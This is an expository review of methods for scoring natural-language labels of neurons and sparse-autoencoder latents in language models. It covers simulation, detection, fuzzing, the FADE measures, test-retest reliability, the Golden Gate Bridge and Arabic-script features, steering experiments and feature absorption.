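In an invented example, the label is "days of the week", and GPT-4 predicts 10 for each day and 0 for every other word. The table compares these predictions with the activations of two neurons.

| | Closed | on | Monday | and | Thursday | until | next | spring | Score |
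|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

Neuron 2 loses points because it doesn't fire on "Thursday". If the passage had mentioned only Monday, both neurons would have scored 1.

Most of the scores were low. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". The average score in layer 10 was 0.147 (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*), and scores were lower in deeper layers and larger models. People wrote better labels than GPT-4, but according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), theirs also scored low. Many of the neurons probably have no short label that fits.

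Bills and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are easier to label. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to better fit the predicted activations, and repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. Part of this gain is automatic, because the search optimises the same score used to judge its results. As with Thurstone's axes, finding directions that are easy to label doesn't show that the network uses them.

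A correlation also gives no direct information about whether the label's errors matter to the network. To check this, Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change when using predicted activations) / (change when using the neuron's average activation)

The ablation score is 1 if the replacement makes no difference, and 0 if it does as much damage as ignoring the input. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

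### Strong passages and random passages

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two versions of the correlation score. The random-only version uses five passages drawn at random from the corpus, and the top-and-random version adds five of the passages that most strongly activate the neuron.

The random-only score is easier to interpret because every passage has the same chance of selection. But a neuron that rarely activates will usually be inactive in all five passages, which leaves no activity to predict. The top-and-random score solves this problem by adding passages that activate the neuron strongly. However, *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that this score penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high, so it tends to accept labels that are too broad.

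*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". All five of the strongest passages contain "2000", so the label does well on them. It loses points only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If 1% of passages contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. A label that is wrong about half of what it covers would therefore get a perfect score about 95% of the time.

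The choice of test passages can also affect which way of writing labels seems best. In OpenAI's experiments, labels based on the five strongest examples scored higher than labels that also drew on weaker ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for SAE latents. Each label was tested on 100 passages spread evenly over the latent's activation range and 100 on which it did not fire. Labels based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages, but their accuracy dropped faster as activations became weaker. Paulo and colleagues note that they would have missed this drop had they tested the labels only on the strongest examples.

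### How accurate were the best labels?

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. They checked these sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fits the label.

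On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels (sensitivity), and 50% of their firings were on inputs that fit (precision). Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. The two figures combine into an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0 when they paired the labels with random neurons, so the labels were informative despite these errors. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

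One fair objection is that this test counts every activation above zero as a firing, while OpenAI had claimed only that labels with such scores account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. A higher threshold might well raise the precision. The low sensitivity is harder to explain away, because with a higher threshold even fewer of the inputs that fit the label would count as firings.

Among the 300 labels, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, partly because all of the labels came from the top of OpenAI's scale, where scores differ little. Still, an OpenAI score of 0.95 gave no more reason to trust a label than a score of 0.8.

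Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons have the effects their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", recorded a neuron's activation, and set the neuron to that value while the model processed the sentence about 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

They did this with groups of neurons on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming the capital of a country. Neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons, except on tasks with numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, though no single neuron changed the model's answers.

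On most of the tasks, using the labels to decide which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. These results do not prove the labels wrong, because a neuron can respond to verbs without helping to choose a tense, and the network may spread information about tense over hundreds of neurons.

### Detection, fuzzing and FADE

Most later scoring methods use a label to sort passages into those that activate a unit and those that don't. Paulo and colleagues introduced two of the most common methods.

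- **Detection:** a language model reads the label and several whole passages, and picks the passages on which the unit fires.
- **Fuzzing:** the model reads passages with some tokens marked, and picks those in which the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

Detection and fuzzing both take much less compute than simulation, but they test different things. A label that names the right word but leaves out the necessary context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Heap and colleagues used a form of fuzzing when they compared trained and random networks.

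Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is good evidence that the scores measure something people care about, though people can also misjudge a unit. In an earlier account of the same work, the research group EleutherAI found that the scoring model was very poor at rejecting passages with the wrong tokens marked.

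Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine four scores.

- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts that fit the label. If p is the chance that one of them activates the unit more than a random passage does, clarity is |2p − 1|.
- **Responsiveness:** a language model rates real passages, taken from different parts of the unit's activation range, as clearly fitting the label, partly fitting it or not fitting it. The partly fitting ones drop out, and the same formula compares the other two groups.
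- **Purity:** this uses the same ratings but sorts the passages from the strongest activation to the weakest. At each passage that fits, we note what share of the passages so far have fitted, and then average these shares. If only the first and third passages fit, purity is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.
- **Faithfulness:** researchers multiply the unit's activation by several factors and let the model continue random texts. If the concept appears in a share R₀ of the continuations when the activation is zero, and in a share R at the most effective setting, faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), with a minimum of 0.

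A label can do well on one of these and badly on another. For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues compared labels based on the strongest examples with labels based on the output tokens a latent promotes. The labels based on examples had higher clarity (0.57 vs. 0.38) but lower faithfulness (0.21 vs. 0.29). Some units are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

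Neurons in the same model had a faithfulness of only about 0.01. However, Puri and colleagues changed neurons and latents by different amounts. They multiplied a neuron's current activation, but for a latent they multiplied the highest activation they had observed. The difference in faithfulness therefore does not show that latents have more influence than neurons.

They also used existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to check whether labels with high simulation scores do well on the other measures. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average label, and lower purity.

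### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

If a label is too broad, it covers inputs on which the unit doesn't fire, so the unit has low sensitivity for that label. If the label is too narrow, the unit also fires on inputs the label leaves out, so the unit has low precision. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

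Suppose we score both labels by detection, with 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones. If "won't" comes before "stop" in 30 of the active passages, the narrow label misses all 30, and its accuracy is 170/200, or 85%. The broad label matches every active passage. If one inactive passage contains "stop", the broad label's accuracy is 199/200, or 99.5%, so detection would hardly distinguish it from a perfect label.

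Clarity gives the opposite result. Every text written from the narrow label contains "don't stop" and activates the latent, so clarity is close to 1. Suppose only 20% of the texts written from the broad label include "don't" or "won't". The other 80% tie with random passages at zero activation. Counting ties as half, p is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and clarity is 0.2.

| Score | Label too broad | Label too narrow |
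|---|---|---|
| Simulation (top-and-random) | small penalty | large penalty |
| Detection and fuzzing | small penalty | large penalty |
| Clarity | large penalty | little or no penalty |
| Responsiveness and purity | depends on the passages | large penalty |
| Faithfulness | not a direct test | not a direct test |

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the scores in a similar way, but classes responsiveness and purity as penalising only narrow labels. Puri and colleagues give one example that fits this and one that doesn't. They report that the label "belt", for a latent that fires on the expression "under someone's belt", was too broad and had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. Another label that was too broad scored low on both responsiveness and purity. The likely reason is that a broad label loses points on these two scores only if the rated passages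 include some that fit the label but barely activate the latent, so "belt" would have scored lower if more of the passages had been about belts that people wear.

A sensible minimum is therefore to report clarity together with detection or fuzzing, since EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of its labels did not lead to texts that activated the latent. Oikarinen and Yan, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, report the more basic problem that many common scores stayed the same even after massive changes to the record of which inputs contain a concept.

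### Would a label get the same score again?

The designer of an intelligence test has to show that it is reliable, meaning that people get similar scores when they retake it. A test must be reliable to measure anything well, but it can be reliable without measuring what its name suggests, as the questionnaire about invented adjectives was.

Van der Ben and colleagues applied this standard to simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

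- the corpus (the Pile, another collection of web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code);
- the sample of top examples, with five random draws of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest;
- the model that writes the label (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each label.

They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

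ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

If the latents' long-run average scores have a variance of 0.01, and repeated scores for the same latent have a variance of 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for one latent differ as much as scores for different latents. The first figure in each table cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

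| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03; 0.16 | 0.15; 0.41 | 0.08; 0.02 | 0.12; 0.11 |
| Sample of top examples | −0.02; −0.05 | 0.18; 0.07 | 0.35; 0.16 | −0.01; −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57; 0.44 | 0.75; 0.85 | 0.30; 0.13 | 0.48; 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86; 0.93 | 0.82; 0.93 | 0.24; 0.27 | 0.65; 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation or detection score, although Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which may have made the results look more consistent. But when the sample of top examples changed, a latent's old simulation or purity score didn't predict its new one, even though every example came from the latent's 100 strongest. Each sample produced a new label and new scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from worse labels and how much from harder test passages.

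Average scores were much more stable. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora. The scores are less reliable for picking out individual latents. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random lists would, or less. Comparing SAE designs is also risky, because the procedural choices together explained more of the variation in scores than the design did.

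Choosing units by an unreliable score also favours those that scored well by chance. This probably happened in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), where OpenAI's original prompt did better than the other prompts on neurons that had scored well with it, but not on neurons chosen at random.

A low ICC can have causes other than a faulty score. If all the latents have labels of similar quality, even small errors in the score will be large relative to the differences between latents, and the ICC will be low. The corpus may also have a real effect, because a latent, like BERT's neuron 221, may have different top examples in different kinds of text. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, since both are general web text, but different latents had the best simulation scores on each.

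The experiment was also small. The Pythia SAE has 16,384 latents, and each corpus had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Only about half of the latents that fired at all did so in ten or more passages. Chance affects the top examples more in a corpus this small than in one with billions of tokens. The published simulation prompt is also written to get one number per passage, although the paper describes scoring token by token, so the scoring may be cruder than OpenAI's.

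Test-makers usually deal with low reliability by making the test longer. A formula named after Spearman and William Brown predicts the reliability of an average over k repetitions from the reliability r of one:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For detection on Pythia, where r is 0.18 when only the sample changes, five draws would give a reliability of 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14. For simulation and purity, where r is about zero, the formula gives no reason to expect more draws to help.

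## Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature: strong firings, weak firings and steering

Researchers at Anthropic tested two of the best-known labels for SAE latents, "Arabic script" and "Golden Gate Bridge". They measured how well each label fits at different activation strengths, then changed the latent's activation and observed the model's output. These tests provide more evidence for the labels than a score from a few passages would. The studies date from 2023 and 2024 and the models are long out of date, but researchers still use the same methods.

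### A measurable stand-in for "Arabic script"

To measure precision over millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues needed a way to recognise Arabic script without a human reader. They gave each piece of text s the score

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

which compares how common s is in Arabic script with how common it is in the whole dataset. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens, so a token that occurs nowhere else is 1/0.0013, or about 770, times as common there. Its score is about 6.6. A token that is equally common everywhere scores 0.

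The latent's precision falls from 98% at its strongest firings to 25% at its weakest, but 25% is still about 190 times the share of Arabic in the dataset.

Bricken and colleagues reported sensitivity only indirectly, through a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the stand-in over 40 million tokens. For two rare yes-or-no variables, the correlation is roughly √(precision × sensitivity). If the latent were simply on or off, its overall precision of 81% and the correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because real activations vary in strength. Some misses occur because many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the last one, while another latent fires on the first.

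A stand-in can also make errors that the latent doesn't. The stand-in for a latent labelled "DNA sequences" missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation, which made the latent look less precise than it was. Few labels are this easy to check by rule, and Bricken and colleagues chose these latents partly because their labels were.

They then looked at the latent's effect on the output, which was separate evidence because the SAE had learned only from neuron activations. They calculated from the weights which tokens the latent makes more likely, and most of those with the largest increases were Arabic characters or pieces of them. When they set the latent to zero, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, even in passages where the latent had been only half as active. When they held the latent at its maximum while the model continued the sequence 1, 2, 3, up to 10, the continuations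 changed in line with the label. All three results support the label "Arabic script", although a one-layer model is an easy case because a latent acts almost directly on the output.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents for the model's middle layer, and 65% of them never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The top examples for one of the latents that did fire all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

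No simple rule can determine whether a text is about the bridge, so they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the latent's firings:

- 3: the label cleanly identifies the text on which the latent fires.
- 2: it is loosely related to that text, or related to the words nearby.
- 1: it is vaguely related, or related only to a more distant part of the passage.
- 0: it is irrelevant.

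The researchers also rated the firings of features labelled as brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For these three and the Golden Gate feature, strong firings fitted the label well, and the ratings fell as activation weakened. The Golden Gate feature's weaker firings included other bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments elsewhere.

Opus rated only text on which the latent fires, so the ratings cannot reveal that a label is too broad. For example, "famous bridges" would also fit every mention of the Golden Gate. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure and made only a basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. In each language, this latent had the highest average activation of all the latents. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.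 This is strong evidence against a narrow label such as "the English words 'Golden Gate'", but the check used only a few sentences that name the bridge, so we don't know from it how often the latent misses less obvious references.

When the feature's activation was fixed at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Their work on a less famous latent is more informative because they tested its label against close alternatives and steered in both directions. The latent fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program, which suggested the label "typos". But it did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose, and it did fire on division by zero, so they settled on "errors in code". When they held its activation at three times its maximum, the model produced a false error message for a correct program. When they held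 it at minus five times its maximum, the model was given a faulty program and produced the output that program would have had without the fault.

### What weak firings could mean

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why labels fit weak firings less well. The SAE may separate concepts imperfectly, or latents with overlapping directions may interfere with one another. The latent may respond weakly to related ideas, or how strongly it fires may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. The label itself may also be slightly wrong. We can add that weak firings may serve a second function that has little to do with the label.

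In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE with 6,144 latents on a version of BERT that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. One latent's strongest examples are about nuclear weapons. Its weaker examples include troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, an attack and a threat from Pakistan. Kerrigan and colleagues summarise the weaker examples as international conflict, but two of the six they print, about a prime minister's political plans and the creation of autonomous states, fit that summary less well.

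Another latent fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle. Its weaker examples include a space probe, which is related in meaning, and someone being "shuttled" from one place to another, which shares only the word. A third mentions the USS Enterprise. Kerrigan and colleagues take this to be the aircraft carrier, but the wording, "like something from the uss enterprise", could equally refer to the ship in *Star Trek*, which appears in another weak example. Some weak firings may also result from the SAE's design, which makes exactly eight latents fire on every token, whether or not eight are relevant.

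Reading such examples can suggest an explanation but seldom shows whether it is right. The transit latent in Claude fired weakly on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. This could reflect an abstract idea of passing through something, or a connection that readers would see only if they were looking hard for one. The two explanations predict different experimental results.

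| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Set only the weak firings to zero | The output changes no more than after random changes of the same size |
| Related meanings | Write texts at different distances from the label, such as other bridges, other landmarks and other cities | Activation falls steadily with distance |
| Graded quantity | Keep the subject fixed and add clues, such as "a red bridge", then "in California" | Activation rises with each clue |
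| Second job | Set the latent to zero only on texts about the other theme | Predictions about that theme get worse |

Templeton and colleagues mention that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve precision without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse, which supports the view that weak firings are noise. But a firing at a tenth of full strength adds only about a hundredth as much to the squared length of the reconstruction, so removing it would do little harm to the reconstruction even if later layers used it. Up to about 300 latents were active on an average token in Claude. If their directions are roughly perpendicular, a hundred firings at a tenth of full strength have the same combined squared length as one at full strength. A test of whether weak firings matter should therefore measure how removing them changes the model's output.

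Related meanings and graded confidence are hard to separate because the same passage can involve both. For example, a passage about Alcatraz is about a nearby landmark and also makes a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge more likely. Adding clues about the bridge without mentioning other landmarks would help separate them, as rounding a corner helped with the curve detectors.

To check whether a latent has a second job, we can also look at what causes its firings. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Insights* for transcoder units, which are close relatives of SAE latents. They sample 100 firings from the whole activation range and give levels with few firings more than their proportional share, so a level with 10,000 firings is only about twice as likely to supply an example as a level with 10. For each firing, they find which earlier units and attention heads (the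 parts of a model that carry information between tokens) contributed most. They then group firings that share many contributors and label each group separately. If the strong and weak firings of the nuclear weapons latent fell into different groups, a second job would be more plausible. If they had the same contributors at different strengths, a graded quantity would be more likely.

These explanations can all be true of the same latent at different levels. Kerrigan and colleagues, citing the two Anthropic studies, call low activations noisier and less important. Their examples support the claim that low activations are noisier, but they did not test importance. They also note that their tool shows correlations with the classifier's predictions, not causes.

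### What makes a latent fire, and what it does

Labeling a latent "Golden Gate Bridge" can mean that it fires on text about the bridge, or that turning it up makes the model talk about the bridge. The first claim concerns the SAE's encoder, which determines when the latent fires, and the second concerns the latent's decoder direction, dᵢ. Steering the latent by changing its activation from fᵢ to v adds (v − fᵢ)dᵢ to the model's activations. Training connects the encoder and decoder, because dᵢ has to help reconstruct the inputs on which the latent fires, but it doesn't depend on what later layers do with that direction.

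Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides separately in Gemma 2. They began with the 20 tokens that a latent's direction points towards most strongly at the output. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear among these 20. For the output score, they turned the latent up while the model read "In my experience," and took the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, the output score is the increase in

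(1 − r/V) × p

A latent that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately did not make the model write "primary", and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A "hair" latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turned up to a suitable strength, it led the model to write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

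Few latents scored high on both measures. Those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third mostly had high output scores and input scores near zero. In the middle, both scores were low. The Golden Gate latent also came from a middle layer, though of a different model, and steering it had an obvious effect. The scores in the middle may therefore be low partly because 20 single tokens don't describe well what those latents do.

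Choosing latents by output score improved steering on AxBench, which scores methods from 0 to 2. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in a later layer. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but part of this comes from comparing their results with the 0.19 and 0.14 that earlier researchers obtained with SAEs. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt scored about 1.07.

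### Labels drawn from outputs and weights

Top examples may tell us mainly about a latent's inputs, but we can also write labels from its effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. In one, they calculated from the weights which tokens the latent's direction promotes. In the other, they turned the latent up on 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. In both cases, a language model then turned the list of tokens into a label.

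Each label was tested against both the inputs that activate the latent and the outputs that steering it produces. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent according to the label and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For outputs, another model read three sets of texts, one produced by steering the latent and two by steering other latents, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

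For SAE latents in Gemma 2's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its results), labels from top examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels from the weights. Across the models tested, top examples gave better labels for inputs, and combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. Labels from top examples therefore give some information about a latent's effects, but they failed this output test about half the time.

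Combining the two labels can also reveal something neither shows alone. One latent fires mainly on text about business and competition, while turning it up promotes words about war. Together these suggest trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents and found them similar in 41 cases and unrelated in 13. In the other 46, one label was more general than the other or they described different aspects of the latent. The labels for these 100 latents had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common among latents in general.

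Golimblevskaia and colleagues also write labels from weights without collecting top examples. They look for tokens with an unusually strong connection to a unit, either directly or through units in earlier layers, and keep only the tokens that activate the unit when the model processes them. For units that respond to particular words, these labels are as good as or better than labels from examples. Units that depend on context have no fixed list of such tokens, so the method cannot describe them properly.

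### Steering at other strengths

*Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a later Anthropic study, made the Golden Gate result look less typical. It tested 29 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about social and political bias. Some effects matched the latents' labels. Raising the setting of an anti-abortion latent from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, compared with about 4% for a latent specifically about immigration. A latent called "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

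The label "gender bias awareness" came from texts about gender bias, and we cannot tell from such texts whether turning the latent up will make answers more or less biased. Steering outside the range from −5 to 5 also worsened the model's general knowledge and reasoning. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Mind the Performance Gap* that steering substantially reduced performance even when it controlled the intended behaviour.

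Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that testing a latent at one steering strength can miss its effects at others. They studied a latent in a small Qwen model whose top examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Adding a moderate amount of the latent's direction reduced that share to 34%, although the top examples might suggest it would stay the same or rise, and the model began to write about contemplation and introspection. Only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so damage to the model's output probably explains much of the change.

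Steering a similar latent in Gemma gave cleaner text. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted its direction, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share speaking as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The text remained almost as varied as usual. They take this as evidence that the label describes only part of the latent's range. The switch to "we" seems to support that, since the label gives no hint of it. But subtracting a disclaimer direction should reduce disclaimers, so the label was incomplete rather than wrong. A wider search of 50 latents in Qwen found no other clear switch, although steering often damaged the text too much to tell.

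They also compared latents with random directions. Subtracting three of Qwen's latents together replaced content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers, including a tomato soup recipe that listed "Vc. 100+" as an ingredient level. Changes of about the same size in random directions did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers, so the effect depended on the directions and not just on the size of the change. But the random directions also made the text less varied, so a change in output is not enough to show that a latent is special.

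### One bridge and 34 million latents

Steering with a latent sometimes has the effect we would expect from its label. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for the Qwen models, includes a latent for classical Chinese that moves a modern Chinese text towards a classical style. But a striking case like this or the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weak evidence about the other labels in the same dictionary.

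The main reason is that Templeton and colleagues picked their four main examples because they were easy to interpret. They said that they wanted only to show that interpretable latents exist. Even if they had drawn four latents at random and all four had behaved as their labels suggested when steered, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 47% of latents do so (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). Because the examples were chosen, we cannot calculate even that lower bound.

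The steering result also fits other labels for the latent. If it represented San Francisco landmarks, amplifying it might still make the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly, since the bridge is the most famous of them. And an activation ten times higher than any the researchers had observed may have effects that never occur in normal use. To learn what the latent normally does, we would have to turn it off while the model processes ordinary text about the bridge and see which predictions get worse, as Bricken and colleagues did with an Arabic feature.

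Successful steering also doesn't show that the SAE has divided the model's activations in the right way. A direction halfway between "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco" would probably make Claude talk about the bridge too, just as a rotated factor in factor analysis can still predict test scores.

Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 neurons. They had Claude 3 Opus label each one and predict its activations on new text, and the latents were easier to predict on average. Random latents also received higher ratings than neurons on the scale from 0 to 3. Both comparisons are better evidence about the dictionary as a whole than the Golden Gate Bridge latent is, but they concern only what makes a latent fire.

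## First-letter features: examples a feature should catch and misses

Anyone who reads the label "Golden Gate Bridge" will expect the latent to fire whenever the bridge comes up. Even reading all of its activating examples can't show whether it does, because any passages it misses are mixed in with millions of others that also have zero activation. To find them, we need a list of inputs that fit the label, made without using the latent.

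In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a concept for which such a list is easy to make. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Their prompts contained a few solved examples and then a new word whose first letter the model had to name. For each letter, they trained a probe to recognise it from the activations at that word, and looked for the latent whose encoder weights most resembled the probe's. These latents varied a lot in how well they identified first letters, and no SAE's latents did as well as the probes.

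### A latent for S that is silent on "short"

Latent 6510 in one of the layer 3 SAEs seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so its top examples would suggest a label about that word, not its first letter.

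Latent 1085 nevertheless carries the information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of that of latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model's score for the letter S fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. When they repeated the test after removing the S component from its direction, the effect almost disappeared. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the direction of the general one.

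The probe and the model's own spelling show that the network represents the first letter of "short", even though latent 6510 doesn't fire on it. The exception comes from the SAE. Relabeling the latent "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words" would describe more accurately when it fires, but the latent would still be a poor guide to what the network represents.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards the gap

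A small example with two latents shows how training can produce such a gap. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction t, both of length one. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activations are x = s for "sun" and x = s + t for "short".

The obvious dictionary has one latent with direction s and another with direction t, and both fire at 1 on "short". In the alternative, latent 1 keeps the direction s but has encoder weights s − t. Latent 2 has the direction (s + t)/√2 and encoder weights √2t. On "sun", latent 1 fires at (s − t)·s = 1 and latent 2 is silent, as before. On "short", the activations are

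f₁ = ReLU((s − t)·(s + t)) = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0

f₂ = ReLU(√2t·(s + t)) = √2

and the reconstruction is still exact:

x̂ = √2 × (s + t)/√2 = s + t

| Dictionary | Latent 1 on "sun" | Latent 1 on "short" | Latent 2 on "short" | Sum on "short" | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| With absorption | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The SAE's loss penalises the sum of the activations, so the dictionary with absorption has a lower loss on "short" and the same loss on "sun". Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the degree of absorption increases. They do not fix the length of the directions, so in their version the sum on "short" falls from 2 to 1. They assume that the specific feature never occurs without the general one, which is true here because "short" always starts with S.

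They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE showed absorption for that pair and still recovered the other two. The same happened in a slightly larger example with BatchTopK, which has no sparsity penalty but limits the number of active latents. Absorption frees a place within that limit for another latent, which can improve the reconstruction.

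In a further experiment, the strength of the general feature varied, and its latent sometimes fired weakly when the specific feature was also present. The latent fired at 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone at full strength, but at only 0.22 when the specific feature accompanied it. When the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75 with the specific feature present, the latent didn't fire at all. This adds another possible cause of weak firings to the list that Templeton and colleagues gave for Claude. An input may fit the label perfectly but activate the latent only weakly, because another latent supplies most of the direction.

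Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the opposite outcome, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. They consider inputs with k specific features active at once, where α² is the squared length of the part peculiar to each. If every active latent costs λ, a single general latent is cheaper than k specific ones when

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

No λ is large enough when k = 1. A token is only one word, so by this calculation a latent for "short" is always worth having if the dictionary has room for it. This may partly explain why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries.

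### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues did the following for each letter:

1. They found the main latents for the letter. If one latent responded to "L" and another to "l", they counted both.
2. They collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired.
3. They estimated how much setting each active latent to zero would lower the model's score for the correct letter, compared with the other letters.
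4. They counted a case of absorption if one latent had by far the largest effect and its direction partly agreed with the probe's.

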